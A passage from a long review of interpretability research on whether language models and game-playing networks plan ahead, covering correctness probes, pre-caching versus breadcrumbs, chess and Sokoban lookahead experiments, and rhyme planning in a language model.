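The effect has not yet appeared elsewhere. On GSM8K, the probe ranked 53 per cent of 253 pairs correctly, with an interval from 45 to 61 per cent. Right and wrong responses hardly differ in timing on that task, so the result is consistent with the timing explanation. On a related model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the figure was 57 per cent of 102 logic pairs. Both intervals include chance, but neither result shows that the signal is absent.

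Kirin also trained a probe to predict which option each response would give, as a more direct test of whether the model had chosen its answer by token 48. On 155 wrong responses, this probe predicted the correct option 70 per cent of the time and the option the response gave only 17 per cent. When paired responses to the same question gave different options, the probe matched the option each response gave 54 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

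This counts against the idea that the model has always settled on its answer early. If the model had committed to a wrong option before token 48 in these responses, the probe should have found that option more often. The model may instead have gone wrong later, starting from a state that contained the right answer. This would fit a finding by Sun and colleagues, cited in Kirin, that the hidden states of failing and successful solutions are similar early in the reasoning and diverge only later. However, almost 88 per cent of the model's readable answers were correct, so the probe learned mainly from cases where the chosen option was also the correct one. It may have learned to find the correct option and missed a commitment that the model stores in some other form.

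### When the model is confident and wrong

The same ambiguity affects every probe trained on correctness. A model's answers are usually right when it judges them to be right, so a probe can score well by detecting that judgement. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separated correctness from the model's judgement by collecting cases where they disagree.

Lu asked four models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, questions about maths and film actors. Each model answered every question eight times, and Lu kept the questions that received both right and wrong answers. Lu then asked the model in a separate prompt whether it believed its answer was correct. The model's judgement conflicted with the truth when it rejected a right answer or accepted a wrong one, such as a response giving 14 × 14 as 197, which it endorsed with a probability of 0.86.

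A simple model of the hidden states shows what a probe should do with these conflicts. Suppose that part of the hidden state varies with whether the answer is right and another part with whether the model endorses it, and call the sizes of these parts *T* and *J*. The simplest probe takes the average state of right, endorsed answers and subtracts the average state of wrong, rejected ones. Its direction contains both parts. In Lu's derivation, the average scores of the two kinds of conflict then differ by:

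*score(wrong, endorsed) − score(right, rejected) = 4(J² − T²)*

The two parts can be told apart only when the labels conflict, because otherwise both push the score the same way. In a conflict, the larger part determines which way the score moves. If *J* is larger than *T*, the probe gives higher scores to wrong answers in which the model has high confidence than to right answers in which it has low confidence.

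The real probes mostly ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. Lu trained one version using only the difference between the model's average states for right and wrong answers, without the model's judgements of its own answers. For each of the four models, Lu trained this probe on maths and tested it on films, then did the reverse. In all eight tests, the probe tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers higher, with AUCs from 0.567 to 0.874. A probe that tracked correctness would have scored below 0.5.

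Lu also used both labels to estimate separate directions for correctness and self-judgement. The self-judgement direction worked on new questions from the same subject in all eight cases, with AUCs from 0.649 to 0.915. The correctness direction beat chance in only one, Llama-3.1-8B on maths. Tran found something similar on short factual questions, where a probe trained on correctness followed the answer that Qwen2.5-7B kept.

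These results don't mean that correctness probes are usually wrong. Lu kept only confident verdicts, and only questions that a model answered both rightly and wrongly, so the conflicts may be rare in ordinary use. The probes read the last token of a finished answer and predicted the verdict that the model gave later, when asked. This is a simple forecast by persistence.

A probe on a coding agent could have a high average AUC even if it tracked the agent's confidence instead of the state of its code, because the two presumably match most of the time.

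### What a reader of the text could predict

If a program can tell from the text of a half-finished response that it is going badly, a probe's success shows little about the hidden state in particular. Kirin tested this with DeBERTa-v3-large, a text model fine-tuned to predict correctness from the prompt and the first 48 tokens. It had a slightly higher AUC than the probe on the first set of logic questions (0.770 against 0.758) and on the second (0.701 against 0.683).

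The result on the first set is fragile. When Kirin labelled each response by the first answer it stated instead of the last, the text model's AUC fell to 0.523, and the probe's was 0.777. Only 29 wrong answers remained in that comparison, fewer than Kirin's minimum. On the second set, which used the better, first-answer labels from the start, the text model and the probe performed about equally well.

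Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked models to write the conclusion that follows from a set of logical premises. They then compared two ways of predicting whether the answer was correct: probes on the writing model's hidden states, and an even simpler method that used ten visible features of the answer, such as its length, format and completeness. With keyword matching as the measure of correctness, the visible features scored 0.870 and the probes 0.856. When two strong language models judged the answers instead, the features scored 0.947 and the probe 0.818 for a model with 4 billion parameters. Combining the features with the probe did not help.

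These models failed mainly by writing fragments and half-conclusions, so wrong answers could be recognised by their form. Keyword matching added to the problem because it depends on the surface of the text, so any hidden state that reflects the surface will seem to predict correctness. Under the strict standard, 15.7 per cent of answers were correct when graded by keywords, but 5.5 per cent when graded by the judges.

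Visible features of an answer can't explain a prediction made before the answer exists. Villuri and colleagues also tested predictions made at that point. Four features of the problem's difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted outcomes better than every hidden-state probe on problems outside the training set. They argue that this kind of experiment can't show that the hidden states hold further information, because the question and the text already explain the probe's success, but they don't conclude that the hidden states hold none.

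### Where the hidden state still adds something

To remove the influence of the answer's wording, Villuri and colleagues turned the task into a yes-or-no question about whether a proposed conclusion follows from given premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered "yes" to all of them, so its answers gave no information about which conclusions were valid. A linear probe on its hidden states still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964 on logical structures absent from the probe's training data.

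Most of this information was also available without a probe. The difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" ranked the conclusions with an AUC of 0.887. "Yes" always had the higher score, but by less when the conclusion was invalid. For Qwen3-8B, the probe did only slightly better than this difference, with an AUC of 0.989 against 0.980.

The probe also picked up a little information that the models' answers did not express. Qwen3-4B answered 82 of the questions wrongly, and the probe gave the right verdict on 63 per cent of these. Most of Lu's probes, by contrast, usually followed the model's answer when it conflicted with the truth. Differences in method may partly explain this. Villuri and colleagues trained their probe on many near-identical puzzles with exact labels, so it could learn to discount whatever pushes the model towards "yes". Lu used plain differences between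 averages, which can't do this, and selected conflicts in which the model was confident. How far a correctness probe follows the model's opinion probably depends on the training examples and the type of probe as well as on the model.

The verdict in the yes-or-no task concerns a conclusion already in the prompt, so the probe gives a better estimate of the present rather than a forecast. The best-supported result about the future, that a probe can often read a model's final answer before its reasoning begins, is also an estimate of the present, since it requires only that the model form an answer early and seldom change it. The evidence that probes can predict whether a written response will be correct is weaker, because features of the question and the visible text predict this about as well in most tests. Kirin's comparison of responses to the same question comes nearest to a real forecast,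 but a word-counting classifier does equally well. None of these experiments gives a reason to think that the model represents reasoning steps it hasn't written yet.

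## Do language models prepare for later words?

Predicting a particular later word is more specific than predicting "pass" or "fail". A probe also can't succeed just by repeating the current word, because the word changes with every token.

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to recover up to three tokens beyond the next one from a single hidden state, using the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J-6B. For example, the next token after "Madison Square Garden is located in" is "New", and the paper tested whether the state at "in" also contains "York". Its best method inserted that state into an unrelated run of the model, after a prompt optimised to bring the information out. This recovered later tokens with about 48 per cent accuracy, compared with 20.1 per cent for a baseline built from counts of adjacent tokens.

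The test was fairly easy to pass. Pal and colleagues used only positions where the model had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. They also supplied the tokens in between, so the transplanted state only had to add information that a token such as "New" didn't already provide. For the token after the next, accuracy was 95 per cent where the model was at least 90 per cent confident of its next token, and 26 per cent where it was less than 30 per cent confident.

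### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why a hidden state might contain information about later words. In "pre-caching", the model computes something that doesn't help with the present prediction but will help with a later one. "Breadcrumbs" are features computed for the present prediction that are also useful later. For example, a model in the middle of a recipe might represent that the text is about baking, because this helps to predict the next word. The same feature makes the model more likely to predict "oven" twenty words later, even if it computed nothing about an oven at the earlier point.

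Breadcrumbs are the equivalent of persistence for word prediction. A probe on ordinary text can predict a later word from information about the present alone, because the topic, the grammar or a stock phrase continues from one word to the next.

To separate the two explanations, Wu and colleagues changed how models learn. In training, software calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the model's prediction errors (the gradient) and adjusts the weights to reduce them. What the model computes at position *i* affects its prediction there and, through attention, all its later predictions:

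*training signal at i = effect on error i + effects on errors i+1, i+2, …*

A model can learn to pre-cache only from its errors at later positions. "Myopic training" stops those errors from changing how the model computes earlier hidden states. Later positions can still read those states, and the model still learns how best to read them. A myopic model can leave breadcrumbs, but its training doesn't reward pre-caching. The "myopia gap" is the amount by which its loss (its average prediction error) exceeds that of an ordinary model, so it measures how much pre-caching helps.

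### A task that forces pre-caching

Wu and colleagues first checked that a transformer can learn to pre-cache at all. They gave small two-layer models a sequence of random numbers *x*, with a switch at each position. When the switch is on, which happens with probability *p*, the model must output a sum over the ten previous numbers:

*yₙ = sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)*

When it is off, the model only has to copy the present number, *xₙ*. The sine of the present number is therefore never useful at its own position. But if the first layer computes each number's sine at that number's position anyway, the second layer at a later position only has to add ten of these sines. Without pre-caching, a single layer has to compute all ten.

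| Chance that a position needs the sum | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.007 | 1.26 |

A model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26, so the myopic models learned little or nothing about the sums. The ordinary models learned to pre-cache even when *p* was 1 per cent and about 90 per cent of the stored sines were never needed. Linear probes confirmed that these models computed the sine of each number at that number's position. The probes couldn't have done the calculation themselves, because *x* and sin(10*x*) have almost no linear relationship.

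### Small and larger models on ordinary text

On real text, pre-caching matters much less, at least in small models. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters from scratch on passages of 64 tokens. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40, while a third version, which couldn't read earlier positions, reached 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of context with breadcrumbs alone.

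Pre-caching might still make a model worse at predicting the next token. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a tension between that task and preparing information for later positions to read, since the same hidden state has to do both. To measure the effect in GPT-2, Wu and colleagues trained a second model that read its past hidden states from the finished ordinary model, so its own hidden states only had to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, just 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. Preparing for later words evidently reduced the ordinary model's next-token accuracy very little.

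Wu and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap grew with size, and they conclude that pre-caching is no longer negligible in the larger models. This evidence is weaker than the GPT-2 result because they started from finished models and continued training them in either the ordinary or the myopic way, so part of the gap could reflect how badly the switch to myopic training disrupts a large model. But the trend is plausible, and today's leading models are far larger than 2.8 billion parameters.

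Arithmetic gives a clearer example. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models to multiply numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to a fixed length. The padding zeros are trivial to predict, so a model can use those positions to work on the product. With longer padding, the ordinary model's accuracy at multiplying two five-digit numbers rose to 99 per cent, while the myopic model's fell from 39 to 5 per cent.

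### Preparation and lookahead can come apart

A model can pre-cache without looking ahead. In the sine task, the model computes and stores a fact about the present number because that fact may be needed later. It doesn't represent any later output or use one to choose its present output.

Lookahead can also occur without pre-caching. In English, a language model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it produces the next word. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) applies the Future Lens method at that point. In late layers, the word after the article was among the probe's five best guesses about 90 per cent of the time, far more often than for matched random tokens. Representing "apple" in advance helps the model predict "an", so even myopic training would reward it. This representation would count as a breadcrumb by Wu and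 colleagues' definitions, although it is about a specific later word, so a small myopia gap doesn't rule out lookahead.

The follow-up study *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) scored the features of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, by how much pre-caching explained them. It then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five positions further ahead. The maps relied less on pre-cached features than on features that served the present prediction. The paper concludes that look-ahead arises from breadcrumbs and "not from implicit planning". The result supports the breadcrumbs explanation, but a breadcrumb can itself represent a coming word, as the case of "a" and "an" shows.

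Most words don't constrain the ones before them so tightly, and in ordinary text probes can predict only a few tokens ahead. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained linear probes on three models to predict the token *k* positions ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens the probes were no longer clearly better than a baseline that uses only token frequency.

### Measuring a horizon without a probe

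A probe's score depends on the probe as well as the model. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tried to avoid this by measuring how much information a model's early and late hidden states share. They trained small models on artificial tasks. One network then compressed all of a model's hidden states over the prompt into one of 256 codes, and another compressed the final-layer state at each later token into one of 64. Each network learned only to reconstruct its own input from the code, not to extract information about the future.

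They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and calculated the mutual information:

*I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]*

Here *p*(*a*, *b*) is how often codes *a* and *b* occur together, and *p*(*a*) and *p*(*b*) are how often each occurs overall. Two fair coins that always land the same way share one bit of information, while independent coins share none.

On strings from an artificial grammar, the shared information had dropped to about a fifth of its initial value after ten tokens. It did not drop this way in a path-finding puzzle, where the prompt lists the connections of a small network in random order and the model must write a path from node 1 to node 2. When the path had two nodes between these endpoints, the prompt's code shared more information with the second than with the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare this to a person working backwards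 from the goal.

The puzzle's design allows a less impressive explanation. Only two connections touch node 2, one for each correct path, so a model can narrow down the last node before the goal to two candidates just by finding "2" in the list, whereas node 1 has at least four neighbours. The grammar models also had to predict every token, while the path-finding models learned only from errors in their answers. Almost everything the path-finding models computed over the prompt could therefore help only with later tokens, so it isn't surprising that it contained information about those tokens.

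Each puzzle also had a second correct path, which the model didn't write, and at least one decoy that started at node 1 but never reached node 2. On the short puzzles that an ordinarily trained model solved, the prompt's code shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct path as with a decoy. On longer puzzles, where that model solved only 60 per cent, the ratio was 1.45. The paths had no intermediate nodes in common, so simple overlap can't explain the difference. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model represents alternative paths before it answers.

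Sion points out that such a signal could arise in several ways. The model may have worked out the alternative path, its hidden states may just encode how the network is connected, or the decoding method may have learned to reconstruct the path. Encoding the connections could well be enough here, because the unused correct path ends beside node 2 and the decoy does not.

### Why their own probes were inconclusive

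Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also tried ordinary probes on the grammar task, but the results were hard to interpret. The probes took all the prompt's hidden states as input, yet they clearly beat guessing only for the next token. Accuracy on later tokens barely changed with distance. Probes that predicted the later hidden state instead of the token had nearly the same error at every distance.

One explanation they give is that the inputs and targets were too large for the probes to learn from. Another is that a probe's error depends on how variable its target is. If a quantity is always zero, a probe can predict it perfectly from a hidden state that contains no information about it. Comparing errors at different distances therefore requires a suitable baseline for each distance.

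Mutual information reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A later state that hardly varies can't share much information with anything. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues scaled their results by the largest value in each experiment but did not adjust for how much each later state varied, so a low value at one token may only mean that there was little to predict. The compression was also severe, reducing about 590,000 numbers to a single code on the short puzzles. The method correctly ranked known amounts of shared information in validation tests, so its comparisons are probably meaningful, but the exact size of a ratio such as 7.6 is not.

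### How far ahead a model sees while it reasons

A model might plan further ahead when it writes out its reasoning, because the steps have to reach an answer. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested this on twelve tasks with two models, Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that they trained on the tasks to get an upper bound on planning. Their probe is a small network that transforms a hidden state and passes the result through the model's own output layer, so it can predict any token in the vocabulary.

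In the specially trained model, the correct token was among the probe's top five guesses more than half the time for the next two positions, and accuracy generally declined after that. The probe predicted further ahead only in tasks such as Parity and Cycle, where the reasoning follows a fixed pattern. In Parity, the model goes through a sequence of digits and decides whether a given digit occurs an odd or even number of times. A probe can predict much of this text from the pattern alone.

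Parity is especially useful because persistence should help little in predicting the final answer. Each occurrence of the target digit switches the running count between odd and even. If the target digit appears at about half of the positions, the current parity doesn't help predict the final parity. All the digits are in the prompt, so a model that looked ahead could work out the answer early. Xu and colleagues found no sign of this. Their probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51 after the second-to-last digit and 0.97 after the last.

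This is consistent with the finding that models sometimes settle on an answer before they reason. Xu and colleagues also found early signals of the final answer on questions that mainly need knowledge. But answers picked from those signals were less accurate on almost every task than the model's direct answers without reasoning, which suggests that the signals reflect a rough first impression rather than a finished solution.

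Their probes for the length of the reasoning had a similar problem. Early hidden states predicted length well in Parity, where the reasoning grows with the number of digits in the prompt. They predicted it poorly in Cycle, where the length depends on the route between two points in a network and the model can't immediately work out that route.

### A horizon that grows as the text gets longer

Foresight may also change during a response. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, asked two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to guess the heights of random British adults, one number after another. Each model wrote 69 lists of 60 guesses, starting from different heights. Regressions on the hidden states predicted nearby guesses much better than distant ones. Predictions eight tokens ahead, or nearly three guesses, improved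 as the list grew, until the regressions explained almost 80 per cent of the variance for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen.

Yan and colleagues explain this in Bayesian terms. A prompt written by a human is slightly unfamiliar to the model, so its first plan is uncertain and soon changes. As the model's own text fills the context, the plan becomes more stable and predicts later tokens better.

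Persistence could produce the same curve. The models always chose the most probable token, which tends to produce repetitive text. If a list starts repeating, its present numbers predict its later ones. Yan and colleagues report no baseline that uses only the numbers already written. Each regression also had several thousand inputs but only 69 examples. Their method discards most of the inputs, but they describe no test on new lists, so some of the fit may be due to chance.

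A second experiment supports part of their account, though it doesn't measure planning. They gave the models 64 random draws from a bell curve and asked for more. With a true mean of 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9 after the random draws and 9.4 after 64 of its own numbers. For Qwen, none of the seven comparisons of this kind was statistically significant.

### How quickly a written plan fades

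An agent can also write its plan down, and the plan then stays in the context, available to the model before every action. *Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) studied how much such a plan still affects the hidden states in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Mehta and Datta asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama agent for a step-by-step plan before its second action. They then replayed the same actions and observations without the request and the plan, and compared the two runs' hidden states just before each action.

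Cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point in the same direction, fell on average from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second. In a smaller Llama model, it fell from 0.382 to 0.068.

Much of this drop may have little to do with plans. At the first action, one history ends with the plan and the other with an observation from the game. By the second, both end with the same action and observation. Any recent message might leave a large trace that shrinks this way, and Mehta and Datta say that a control would need filler text of equal length. The agent's later comments can also repeat parts of the plan, and these comments remain in the history without the plan, so a small distance doesn't show that the model has stopped using the plan. In an exploratory test with Qwen3, a reasoning model, the distance grew over time instead.

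Mehta and Datta also trained a linear probe to predict the distance from the hidden state alone. Since the distance shrinks with each action, a probe could do well by detecting how many actions had passed, which the hidden states encode almost perfectly. They therefore compared the probe with a baseline given only the number of actions. On tasks held out of training, the baseline explained 57.5 per cent of the variance and the probe 84.7 per cent. The hidden states evidently contain information about the distance beyond the number of actions, although Mehta and Datta chose the probe's layer using the full dataset, which may have inflated its score.

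Preserving the plan didn't make the agent more successful. The agent completed 56.7 per cent of its runs with the full history, 22.0 per cent when software deleted all but the most recent messages, and 20.7 per cent when the software kept the plan as well as those messages. In separate tests, neither repeating the plan nor shifting the hidden states along the measured direction reliably improved performance. The agent seems to have relied more on its record of past events than on its stated plan.

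### Why the horizons differ

These studies give very different answers to what sounds like one question.

| What the method predicts or compares | How the signal changes with distance |
|---|---|
| Exact token in ordinary text | Near the baseline at 8 tokens |
| Exact token in written reasoning | Top-five accuracy above 50% for 2 tokens |
| Compressed later state, artificial grammar | About a fifth left after 10 tokens |
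| Effect of a written plan on an agent's state | About a quarter left one action later |
| Whether an agent's code passes its tests | Still above chance after 50 steps |

Differences in what the probes predict explain much of the spread. In the coding-agent study, the median run had about 700 tokens per step, so 25 steps correspond to roughly 17,000 tokens. If probes can't predict exact words more than about ten tokens ahead, a forecast at that distance surely rests on something that changes slowly, rather than on the wording of future edits. It could rest on the status of the code, the difficulty of the task, or a coarse intention, such as which file to repair. A probe for exact tokens could easily miss such an intention.

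A probe can also predict further ahead in a repetitive list or a fixed pattern of reasoning, whether or not the model does anything different. The measures use different thresholds, such as "above chance", "above 50 per cent" and "a fifth of the maximum", so they aren't equivalent. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) adds that in studies of future tokens the researcher fixes the distance in advance. A horizon found this way is the distance at which a chosen score drops below a chosen threshold, and it needn't match any distance over which the model plans.

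None of these measurements shows that a model uses information about a later word to choose an earlier one. The transplants in *Future Lens* show that a model can turn a hidden state into later words in a new context, but not that "York" influenced the choice of "New". Myopic training comes closer to showing this, because models do worse without pre-caching, but the decline is in their later predictions. A direct test requires changing the representation of the later word and checking whether the words leading up to it change too, as researchers have done with rhymes.

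## Where have experiments shown a plan guiding what a network does?

Experiments that change a network's internal state have found the clearest evidence of planning in networks that play games. Games have exact rules, and a well-chosen position has a single best line of play, so researchers know what a plan should contain before they look for it. Language models have passed similar tests mainly on rhymes and short programs, and the results differ a lot between models.

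### Future moves inside a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search, so that it picks a move in a single pass. The network treats each of the board's 64 squares the way a language model treats a token, so each square has its own hidden state.

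The experiments used about 22,500 puzzles that the chess network Leela solves and a weaker version of it doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. (Each side's turn counts as one move here, so the rook move is the third.) If Leela looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about the rook move.

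To test this, the researchers ran Leela on each puzzle and on a slightly altered board, for example with one piece removed. They then copied the hidden state of a single square from the altered run into the original one, a technique called activation patching. They chose alterations that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's, because such a change should have little effect on simple rules of thumb.

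They measured the effect in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that Leela gives to the right move. Patching the square where the third move lands, at layer 10, lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. For comparison, they took the most influential square in each puzzle from the 61 that remained after excluding the altered square and the squares where the first and third moves land. Its average effect was only 0.55.

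A further experiment makes it less likely that h4 matters only because of how the board looks now, for instance because the square has an open line to the enemy king. Some of Leela's attention heads (the units that move information between squares) follow the moves of one type of piece, so a "rook head" links squares that are a rook's move apart. To work out what a rook on h4 would attack, Leela could use its rook heads to carry information out of h4, although no rook stands there yet. Jenner and colleagues blocked this flow in the heads for whichever type of piece makes the third move, but left the link to the piece's starting square intact. The log odds of Leela's top move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other types of piece had little effect. A network that evaluated only the present board would be unlikely to depend on what a piece could attack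 from a square it hasn't reached.

They also found a head that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square, where it is used to choose the first move. Setting this one attention value to zero, out of about 1.5 million, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. The probe that reads the third move with 92 per cent accuracy is consistent with this, since the same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on an untrained copy of Leela.

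The result holds for positions chosen to require lookahead. The opponent replies on the square where the first move landed, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece, in 83 per cent of these positions, compared with 47 per cent of the puzzles before selection. The effects were weaker in the remaining positions. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play, so they could not tell whether Leela compares several lines.

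*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. The probes were less accurate for later moves, and their accuracy at the seventh move was low but still higher than for an untrained network. Later moves mattered much more in some types of puzzle than in others. In 609 puzzles with alternative lines of play, corrupting the squares of one line often made Leela switch to the other, as one would expect if it considered both.

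The opponent's replies are an exception. Probes could recover information about them, but patching their squares had no significant direct effect when those squares were different from the player's own. Leela may use the information in an indirect way that patching misses, or may not use it at all.

### A plan that the network overrides

A plan can affect a network's output without determining it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela would choose after each layer. In many puzzles, a middle layer ranked the right move first, but the final output was a different move. They repeated the earlier tests on 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles". The square of the third move again had an unusually large effect, and the probe could still read the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on solved puzzles.

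The forgotten solutions tend to look risky. About 87 per cent involve a sacrifice, and Leela replaced the right move with a quiet one in 68 per cent of cases. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the later layers favour safe play, which usually helps but is wrong in these positions. They shifted Leela's hidden states to make it give less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led Leela to solve 519 it had previously missed and fail 129 it had previously solved.

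Leela's training targets don't seem to have favoured the wrong moves. When the researchers ran the search that supplies those targets, it put an average of 93 per cent of its weight on the right move. Leela also estimated a higher chance of winning after the right move in 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles when it was given the position after each move.

This is a problem for forecasting behaviour from internal states, and it is separate from persistence. A probe could correctly read Leela's winning line and still predict the wrong move. A coding agent might similarly represent a working fix but write a more conventional patch, although the chess results don't show that this happens.

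### Planned routes in Sokoban

Unlike a chess puzzle that tests a single decision, Sokoban requires a long series of decisions, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned by trial and error to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. "Model-free" means its designers gave it no explicit model of the game for trying out moves. The network has three layers, each with a memory of 32 numbers for every square of the grid, and updates this memory three times before each action. It solves 97.3 per cent of new levels.

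For Bush and colleagues, a planner must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. To look for plans, they trained a linear probe on the 32 numbers for one square. The probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off that square, or that it would never push one off that square again.

In the second layer, the probe of the agent's memory had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four directions. A baseline probe given only the contents of that square of the board scored zero for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. This baseline is very weak, because a single square contains almost no information about a route. But when both probes were given a 3-by-3 patch, the memory probe still scored much higher, at 0.93 to 0.94 compared with 0.40 to 0.42 for the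 board probe. Across the whole grid, the predicted directions mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets.

Good predictions alone could come from learned habits, so the researchers also examined how the decoded routes changed over time. In each of 1,000 levels, they held the agent still for the first five steps, which gave it 15 extra updates. The board stayed the same, but the decoded routes became better predictions of what the agent would later do. Persistence is a poor fit for this result because the agent can see the whole board from the start, so an estimate of its present condition should improve little with more time.

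They then built levels in which short-sighted play fails. A box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and pushing the box onto the target blocks the way to another box at the far end. The agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time when the corridors were two squares long, but it needed three extra steps to solve at least half when they were 14 squares long. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan at first includes the push that blocks the corridor. The plan then grows backwards from the far end, and when it reaches the entrance, the planned first push changes.

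### Rewriting the agent's plan

A probe's weights also give researchers a way to write to the agent's memory. For each possible prediction *k*, such as "right" or "never", the probe has a vector *w*ₖ of 32 weights. Adding this vector to the memory of a square encourages the agent to represent that prediction there:

*new state = old state + w*ₖ

Bush and colleagues made 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one. The agent took the short path when they did not interfere. They wrote "never" on the squares of the short path and wrote the appropriate direction on the first square of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long path. In a second set of 200 levels, they did the same with routes for pushing a box. The ranges below cover the agent's three layers.

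| What they redirected | Vectors from the trained probe | Random vectors of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The route of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

Much of the effect came from the "never" marks, especially for the agent's own path, where success fell sharply without them. These marks might act as imaginary walls, which would redirect an agent whether it planned or only avoided obstacles.

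The more convincing intervention used levels like the corridor ones. Without extra time, the agent solved none of the 200 levels. The researchers then added a single direction to the agent's activations for the entrance square, as if it already planned to step into the corridor there. The agent could then solve levels it would otherwise have failed, and the intervention worked very well in the second layer. Solving such a level means first pushing the nearby box out of the way, so a representation of a later step improved the agent's present action, as lookahead in the strict sense requires.

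The agent's plans can also go out of date. When Bush and colleagues removed a wall partway through a level, opening a shorter route, the agent sometimes switched to it and sometimes kept its old plan. They suggest that the agent may treat some plans as complete and stop searching. In those cases the plan persists too, and a probe could predict the agent's behaviour many steps ahead by reading a decision it made earlier.

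### Why a horizon probe can miss a plan

Bush and colleagues also trained a probe, much like the ones in the coding-agent study, to predict the agent's action *n* steps later, for *n* from 1 to 10. Although this probe took a layer's entire memory as input and had 64 times as many parameters as the probe for a single square, it performed only slightly better than a baseline that took the board as input.

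The agent evidently stores its plan as the direction to go from each square, not as a list of actions in time order. If the plan contains routes for several boxes, it's hard to identify with a linear probe which one the agent will be following in six steps.

This agent plans, yet the horizon probe barely detected it, so a poor score on such a probe is weak evidence against planning. Horizon probes do succeed on coding agents, but they predict pass or fail, which an agent couldn't follow as a plan. The Sokoban researchers had to guess the form of the plan before they could find it, and that form is much easier to guess for a grid with boxes than for a software project.

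### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known evidence for planning in a language model comes from a rhyming couplet. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised until the last word and then found one that rhymed and made sense, or it could have chosen "rabbit" first and written a line that led there.

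The researchers had trained a second, more readable network to imitate the model's MLP layers. It has 30 million features, units that often respond to a recognisable concept, such as a particular word or sound. The researchers worked backwards from "rabbit" to find the features that had contributed to it. Important contributions came from features active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, although the researchers had expected it to improvise. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which later made the model more likely to write "rabbit" at the end of the line.

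This trace describes the imitation, which reproduces the original model imperfectly, so the researchers tested the explanation on the original. They suppressed the features for the planned words and for the rhyme, and replaced them with features for other words and rhymes. These changes strongly affected the probability of the last word. In one test they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green", taken from another poem. They tried this at each token in turn, and it worked only at the line break.

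*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, by Nainani and colleagues, describes an experiment in which Lindsey's team suppressed a model's early representation of "rabbit". The line then ended in "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". The words leading up to the rhyme had changed too, so the representation affected more than the last word. That makes it a case of lookahead, although over only about six tokens.

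Lindsey and colleagues report finding features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, their tool may have missed the features, or the model may not have planned. Across all the kinds of task they studied, their tracing method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes.

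### What should count as planning?

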